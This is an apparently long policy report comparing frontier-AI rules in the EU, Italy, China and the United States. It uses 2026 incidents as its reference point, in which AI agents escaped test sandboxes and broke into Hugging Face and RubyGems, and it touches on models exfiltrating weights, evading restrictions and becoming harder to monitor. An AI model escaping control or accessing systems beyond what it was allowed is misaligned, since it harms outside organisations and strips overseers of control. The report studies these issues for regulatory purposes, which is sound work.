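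Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, doubts that even an air gap would be enough, because isolated computers might communicate through heat. Dellinger (2026) agrees that this is possible in *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He’s Right*, but thinks there are more realistic threats to deal with first. The incidents of 2026 support Dellinger, since the models at Anthropic, Meta and Irregular reached the internet over ordinary connections that somebody had forgotten to switch off.

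## The EU AI Act and China's rules on generative AI

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the EU's AI Act had been in force for almost two years. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not investigate or fine developers of frontier models under it until 2 August, about three weeks after the attack. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence". Italy and China had both acted within nine months of ChatGPT's release, though mainly against other dangers.

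### From proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The proposal mainly regulated uses of AI. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and applied most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. It did not clearly cover companies that built general-purpose models with no particular use in mind.

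EU governments had begun to discuss that gap before ChatGPT appeared. Six days after its release, they adopted a negotiating position that extended some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose AI but left the details for later. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for developers of the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy resisted such binding rules, partly to protect European start-ups. Negotiators agreed on a text in December 2023.

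| Step | Date | Time since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 21 April 2021 | 19 months before it |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 1 year 8 months |
| Duties begin for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 3 years 8 months |
| Deadline for models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 4 years 8 months |
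| Rules for high-risk systems begin | 2 December 2027 | 5 years |
| Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products begin | 2 August 2028 | 5 years 8 months |

About five years and three months passed between the proposal of the EU AI Act and its enforcement. Of the 44 months between ChatGPT's release and enforcement, lawmakers and governments used 20 to finish the law and bring it into force. The other 24 were lead time that they wrote into the law. Companies needed some of that time to learn what the law required, and the Commission had to hire staff. But two years is long compared with the pace of releases. A leading lab would release about four frontier models in that time at the median pace of 2023, and about 15 at the median pace of early 2026.

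The first year of duties was also lenient. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission said it would treat companies that had signed its code of practice as acting in good faith, even if they didn't keep every commitment immediately. Models already on the market got two more years to comply. These included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, o3 and Grok 4, so the Act did nothing to speed up the late or missing safety reports for those five models.

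The EU AI Act came too late for the models released from 2022 to mid-2025. Its duties for developers began in August 2025, but enforcement did not begin until later. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, after both the duties and their enforcement had begun.

The last two dates in the table were originally August 2026 and August 2027. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them by 16 and 12 months, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The European Commission had proposed changes because consultations in 2025 revealed "implementation challenges". The delay mainly affects people whose job or loan applications are assessed by an AI system, and doesn't affect the duties of frontier developers. The rules at the centre of the 2021 proposal will therefore take effect last, more than six and a half years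 after the Commission proposed them.

### Duties before a release

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it built the model, give businesses that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before putting the model on the market. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements, but not the most powerful ones.

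The duties that matter most for safety apply only to models with "systemic risk", roughly those that could cause harm on a large scale because of their advanced abilities or wide reach. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the text. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use;
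- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

Under the AI Act, providers don't need the Commission to approve their tests before they launch a model. Article 55 sets no minimum testing period, so a company that gave its testers a few days, as OpenAI reportedly did with o3, would not automatically break it. To prove a breach, the Commission would have to show that the hurried tests fell short of the state of the art.

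#### The computing threshold

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that computers perform. Developers often estimate the total with

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens the figure is $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, and the presumption applies.

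The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Either can happen well before training ends, so the Commission may hear of a model before anyone knows what it can do. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, either because it isn't among the most capable or for some other reason. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

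Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. A small model trained on a larger one's answers, or on specialised biological data, can be dangerous while staying far below the threshold. The Commission can therefore designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but this depends on someone noticing the model in time.

### The Code of Practice

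Article 55 leaves providers to work out what a good evaluation looks like. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives much of the detail. It is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to Soares. X, the social network that had merged with xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A company that doesn't sign still has the legal duties and must convince the Commission that it meets them in another way.

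Under the Code's safety chapter, a signatory writes a safety framework and decides in advance how much risk it will accept from four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before placing a model on the market, it normally gives the AI Office a report, close to a safety case, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code allows a short delay if the company acts in good faith and supplies an interim report. The public may see only a summary.

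Signatories also have to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless they can show that the model is as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or they search and find nobody qualified. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described outside testing as an obligation under the Act. But Article 55 requires adversarial testing without saying that outsiders must do it, so Meta could argue that careful testing by its own staff is enough.

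The Code requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life and to run lighter tests at set points during development, for example when training reaches a certain amount of computing power or more people get access. They must also guard against insiders, including the model itself, which might copy out its own weights or sabotage the company's systems. Sandboxes are among the measures the Code lists. Its drafters had thus anticipated the type of failure that occurred a year later, when OpenAI's sandboxes failed during its cyber tests even though the company had signed the Code.

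### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since August 2026 the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model and evaluate it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also ask a provider to restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The maximum fine, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. With turnover $R$ in euros, that is

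$$F_{\max} = \max(15\text{ million},\ 0.03R).$$

The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million. A company with €50 billion in turnover could face a fine of €1.5 billion.

The AI Office began using its powers by requesting information from companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents providers of such models. More than 30 companies had to explain why they hadn't published summaries of their training data. In a second set of requests, the AI Office asked leading developers how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor use after release.

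On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the summer's incidents. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, says that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies around the turn of the year. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had so far sent only requests for information.

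Four months is a short time to build a case against a large company, so the absence of a fine is still weak evidence that the Commission lacks capacity. A better reason for doubt is that the AI Office employs about 125 people, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and they cover far more than frontier models. Another is that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, as civil-society groups and researchers point out in an open letter described by Uuk. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

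The Commission's legal power to inspect a model is also of limited use if another government controls whether the model can leave the country. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency negotiated for months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, because the US government had restricted the model's distribution abroad.

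#### An unreported incident

In May 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI sent the AI Office no formal incident report. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI may not have broken the law, because the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Its definition of a serious incident lists death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that breaks into a software library and takes nothing of value may fall outside all of these, and near misses are the cases most likely to go unreported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*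 (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

### Whether the Act reaches a model in testing

A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, both from its definition of a general-purpose model and from its scope. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, conclude that the current rules don't cover research and testing and that Europeans are unprotected against dangerous experiments.

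The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main pre-training run to its retirement (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said officials can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

Article 55 gives the Commission some support, because it names development as a possible source of systemic risk. But the article sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, and the definition of those models excludes any that are still only research projects. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when something goes on the market. On that reading, a developer must examine how it built a model that it sells, but the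 Act does not cover a prototype that it never sells.

There are ways around the exemption. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, also took part in the attack, so the Commission could start with that model. According to Bloomberg's sources, it could also treat the breaches as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model also counts as placed on the market if a company uses it internally in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. A model that writes the code for a company's products might qualify, but one that the company only tests probably wouldn't. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

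Even if the Commission is right, Regnier's condition is met only after control has failed and the effects have reached the EU, so a regulator could help the outsiders whose computers were affected only after the attack. The Code's rules on sandboxes and tests during development could work earlier, which is why Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested that officials check whether OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping those commitments. He also wants regulators to specify what they could require, which might include limiting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

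### Italy's order of March 2023

EU lawmakers were still arguing over general-purpose models when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, on 30 March 2023, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order came four months after ChatGPT's release and relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that had applied since 2018. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy within about a day.

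The authority gave several reasons. It said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. It also said ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people and OpenAI did not check users' ages. A fault on 20 March had also shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. In April the authority listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI published more information, let people object to the use of their data in training and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The service returned on 28 April. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

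The Italian order is good evidence that governments had legal means to stop a chatbot in 2023. A single national authority with clear powers acted before the EU had finished writing its AI law, and OpenAI changed its product within weeks. But the authority relied on the GDPR, an existing law that protects personal data. It could demand an age check, but it would have had no obvious ground for an order if it had found that ChatGPT helped with hacking or weapons. The authority also acted after the release, when millions of people had already given OpenAI their data.

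### China's assessment and filing

China was the first large country to require a check before a generative AI service could be released to the public. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on 11 April 2023. In July, it and six other government bodies issued a softer final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The measures took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release and almost three years before the Commission could enforce the duties in the EU AI Act.

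The regulator was quick partly because it reused existing rules. Since 2018, Chinese internet services that could influence public opinion had needed security assessments, and since 2022 companies had filed details of their recommendation algorithms with the state. Article 17 of the Interim Measures extends both duties to generative AI services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". In practice, that covers most public chatbots. The company assesses its service and submits the results, and officials can examine the documents and test the model. A company that needs this filing can't lawfully launch without it, so it works much like a licence.

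Baidu, the search company, let invited users try its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, when the first group of companies received clearance. OpenAI never officially offered ChatGPT in mainland China. Most Chinese users therefore got access to this kind of chatbot only after the rule was in place.

#### What the assessment covers

A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how companies should carry out the assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial offences such as stealing trade secrets, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The first group includes undermining state power, damaging the country's image, and promoting terrorism and violence.

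Companies check samples of their training data and discard sources in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. They also test the finished model on questions from a bank of at least 2,000:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers across the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% |
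| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% |

These tests have published pass marks, which the EU's Article 55 doesn't set. The third is sensible because a chatbot that refuses everything would easily pass the second. But a model can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and pass the first test, or answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and pass the second. A regulator can accept such rates for offensive or politically unwelcome content, especially if filters catch some of the bad answers, but not for help with weapons.

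The standard does mention catastrophic risks. It tells companies to pay attention to long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, and to possible misuse for malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for any of these. A company could therefore complete the assessment without finding out whether its model can break into other computers or help a novice make a pathogen.

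The Interim Measures have the same gap as the EU's Act, but it is explicit in Article 2, which exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A pre-launch review of chatbot answers isn't designed to detect a model getting past its restrictions, as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did during a test. The measures also don't clearly apply to a developer that only publishes weights for others to download, which is how many people abroad get Chinese models.

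China adopted and enforced its rules early, and they are aimed mainly at what a chatbot tells the public. They show that a government could require tests before release in 2023. The Chinese regulator could also add tests for hacking or biological weapons to its existing procedure, which would probably take less time than the EU needed to create a testing procedure.

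## The United States: voluntary commitments, state laws and stalled bills

Most of the leading developers are American, but as of December 2026 Congress had passed no law requiring them to test a frontier model before releasing it. Two presidents relied on executive orders and voluntary commitments from developers, while states passed their own AI laws.

| Step | Date | Binding? | Before release? | Internal deployment? |
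|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | No | Yes | Only the security of unreleased weights |
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 to January 2025 | Yes, but only to report | Yes, from training onwards | Yes, through the reports on training |
| California's SB 1047 | Veto in September 2024 | Never became law | Would have applied | Would have applied |
| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | Yes | Yes, mainly through published documents | Yes, through the framework and reports to the state |
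| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Yes | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Yes | Much as in California; annual audits not tied to a launch | Much as in California |
| Trump's order on early access | June 2026 | No | Yes, up to 30 days | No |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | No | Yes, during training | Not by name |

### Promises and a short-lived order

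In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised the White House that they would put new models through internal and external testing before release. They also promised to protect unreleased weights and to report publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies joined in September. The promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so they excluded GPT-4. No agency could enforce them, so the government had no penalty to apply when OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks for only one week in spring 2024.

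President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 drew its legal force from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Anyone training a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the weights and what red teaming found. This duty began with training, so it covered even models that a company never meant to sell. But the order gave the department no power to reject a model, so a developer could release one immediately after reporting an alarming result.

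President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three months later, OpenAI released o3, which some testers had only days to test. Had the order still been in force, the company might have had to send the government its test results, but it could have kept its launch date.

### California's veto and its second attempt

California came close to adopting a much stricter rule. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. The developer could not have released the model, or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.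 Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but objected to selecting models by size and cost. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill did not account for where people used a model, and would impose strict standards on even a large model's most basic functions.

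Wiener replied that the veto left the most powerful AI companies without any binding restrictions, since Congress was paralysed and voluntary commitments rarely work out well for the public. Newsom was right that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, but that is mainly a reason to cover more models. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations.

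SB 53 is a disclosure law. A large developer must publish its safety framework and model reports, follow the framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours. It must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, so the state can learn about a model before its public release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

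SB 53 doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model, whereas SB 1047 would have. A company can test a model for only three days and still comply, provided its framework doesn't promise longer testing and its report is truthful. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the state trusts companies to design the precautions because they know most about the risks, but it makes them disclose the evidence and gives officials the means to check it. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better rules. This is a sensible way to start when nobody knows which rules work, though it does little for anyone harmed in the meantime. Ziosi also calls SB 53 a first step and says that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

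### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its original version, like SB 1047, would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than SB 53's, and created an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers.

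According to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 is functionally the same as the California and New York laws but would also require large developers to hire third-party auditors. The state senate passed it 52 to 5 in May 2026, eight days after its announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour. Scott Wisor of the non-profit Secure AI told legislators that three leading companies had reported that their own models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon.

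Jeremy Kudon, who heads a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audits an expensive requirement for firms with few or no lawyers. That objection is weak against this bill, which applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. His other complaint, that each state's additions undermine a common national standard, is stronger. The audits also check only whether a company complies with its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass easily.

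### Early access and the White House Accord

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before they release them to "other trusted partners", but developers can decline. R&D World reports that the figure was earlier 90 days. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, so if a developer gave partners access two months before the public launch, the government could have access about three months before the launch. The order selects models by their hacking ability, which officials measure with a classified benchmark, so it could miss a model that is dangerous only in biology.

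Meanwhile, the administration was restricting models without a published procedure. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the June suspension of Anthropic's models barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing them. Five Democratic senators wrote in August that OpenAI, too, had limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. They warned that customers who fear sudden interruptions may switch to Chinese open-weight models, and asked for a process set out in law. By then the White House had reportedly finished its framework for the voluntary reviews but had not disclosed its contents.

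On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
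- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

The Accord covers training, the stage at which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the one-page text isn't legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. OpenAI later linked its embedded assessments to the Accord, but Altman had promised such assessments more than two weeks before the signing, so the Accord doesn't fully explain them.

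### The bills in Congress

Several senators wanted to make early access compulsory. Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) puts the minimum fine at $100,000 for each day that a non-compliant model stays available. At that rate, a year of non-compliance would cost $36.5 million, which a company with billions in revenue could choose to pay rather than comply. Neither Warner's bill nor a separate one for 45 days of access before release got through Congress.

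In September John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to fast-track a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models. He asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can stop, and Rand Paul objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul worried such an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Paul's objection is little evidence of how a full vote would have gone.

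#### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal began as a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June. They split it into smaller bills. The one on frontier safety, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold by regulation, but not lower it if smaller models became dangerous.

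Large developers would have to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether to deploy a model or use it internally. An outside auditor would check compliance every year. The very largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also face assessments by government-licensed organisations. Losing control of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was seriously harmed, which is clearer than the EU's definition of a serious incident.

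The licensed organisations would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines this by comparing risk with benefit, taking account of probability and size. In simplified form, the test is

$$B > \sum_i p_i h_i,$$

where $B$ is the expected benefit of the model, $p_i$ the probability of a catastrophe and $h_i$ the harm it would do. A one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 billion in damage counts as an expected loss of $100 million, so a model expected to bring $1 billion in benefits would pass. The difficulty is that nobody can estimate $p_i$ well. The benefits also go largely to the developer and its customers, while the damage may fall on people who never used the model.

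*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven bills from the House Science Committee had reached the floor. It also reported that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act, which sits with another committee. Trahan has since begun to revise the Act. According to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

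#### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

The Senate negotiators went further by seeking a duty of care, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the talks and disagreed mainly over who should run the safety tests. The negotiations had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

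Anthropic has privately given members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. It would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only this department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington.

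#### Who could stop a model

| Proposal | Who could stop it | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | An imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Senate draft | The government; the company could then go to court | That the model is unsafe; no published definition |
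| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk on the same scale, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from the developer's control |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | That the system caused one of certain catastrophic incidents |

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could also suspend development or internal use. The Secretary could therefore stop a research model that its developer never planned to sell.

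The Senate draft and Anthropic's differ on whether the government must persuade a judge before blocking a model or can block it and leave the company to sue. A model would probably stay available while officials sought a judge's approval, but would probably stay off the market during a company's lawsuit. Anthropic has a direct interest in the question because the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models in June without asking a judge. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model and appears to rule out a repeat of the June suspension.

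Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft require strong proof. Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents the labs have disclosed caused deaths on a large scale or more than $1 billion in damage. Officials could still argue that a future attack might cause such harm, since both texts refer to risk. But they would need evidence before the harm occurred, and the developer would hold most of it.

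### The dispute over state law

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want one national standard to replace what they call a patchwork of state laws. The White House made the same argument in a statement quoted by Maui Now, saying that conflicting state laws "would undermine American innovation". An earlier, blunter attempt to limit state laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.

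In December 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue and that a group of Democratic senators proposed a bill to block the order.

The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would suspend for three years state laws on how companies develop models, but leave states free to regulate how people use them. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two industry associations among the draft's supporters, and the trade union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen among those who objected to overriding state laws. Development matters most for frontier safety, since the breaches of 2026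 happened in training and testing.

Much of the dispute is about whether a federal law should be a ceiling or a floor for state laws. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, a ceiling would override New York's 72-hour deadline, while a floor would let New York keep it. In a letter to the Senate, ARI (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, and 19 other organisations asked for a strong floor, arguing that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. Trahan's revision moves towards their position, since it would override only less strict state laws.

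The case for uniformity is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general, because the three state laws are so similar. An override could also leave a gap, because the FRONTIER Act would give large developers a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. If state duties lapsed as soon as the act passed, California would lose a rule already in force and wait a year for its replacement.

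### The new Congress and public opinion

Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau and colleagues give margins of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass before it ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

If Trump, who opposes slowing the industry down, vetoes a bill, Congress would need two thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. On those margins, Democrats would need the votes of at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Getting past a filibuster, which takes 60 senators, would require four Republicans. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on the core ideas of a law or on whether it should override state laws.

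Public opinion gives legislators some reason to pursue AI regulation. In the September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans chose "too fast". Roughly eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. The poll doesn't show whether people would prefer a 30-day review, an annual audit or a ban.

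### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not waited for Congress. In 2025 he had already told AI companies that existing state law applied to them, according to California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The state makes two claims, both under law that is much older than frontier models:

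- **Unfair competition.** OpenAI allegedly misled the public about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
- **Public nuisance.** Unsafe testing allegedly endangers a considerable number of people, and its potential harm outweighs its social value.

No court has ruled on either claim. Some of the underlying facts are hardly in dispute, because OpenAI published a technical report describing the breach and the warnings that staff missed. According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The claims that OpenAI deceived anyone and that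 the breach was the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth first remain allegations.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general, according to the full statement in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other labs did have similar incidents, so his complaint about whom the state chose to sue is fair, but it doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI's testing was unsafe.

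The nuisance claim could apply more widely than most of the rules written for AI, because it doesn't depend on whether a company has released its model. OpenAI can argue that tests of hacking ability have great social value, since safety researchers ask for them. The state's best reply is probably that OpenAI already had monitors for dangerous behaviour and didn't use them on this test. A court could then find the test valuable and still object to how OpenAI ran it.

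The deception claim would give voluntary promises some legal force, since a company that advertises a safeguard and doesn't use it may have misled people. It would also give developers a reason to stay silent, because one that promised nothing about its testing would be harder to sue on this ground than one that published detailed commitments, unless a law such as SB 53 required it to publish them.

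The financial penalties may be small. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI entities would together pay $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each person OpenAI had misled as a separate violation. The state also asks the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. Such an order could set binding conditions on how OpenAI tests unreleased models, but the state could ask for it only after those models had broken into other people's computers.

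## Why releases ran ahead, and the case that they did not

Competition, poor measurement and slow legislation are the usual explanations for models that reached the public before the tests, safeguards or laws meant for them. The remedy depends on the cause, because one company can't end the competition by slowing down on its own, and a law that requires tests achieves little if nobody knows how to build good ones.

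### The race between developers

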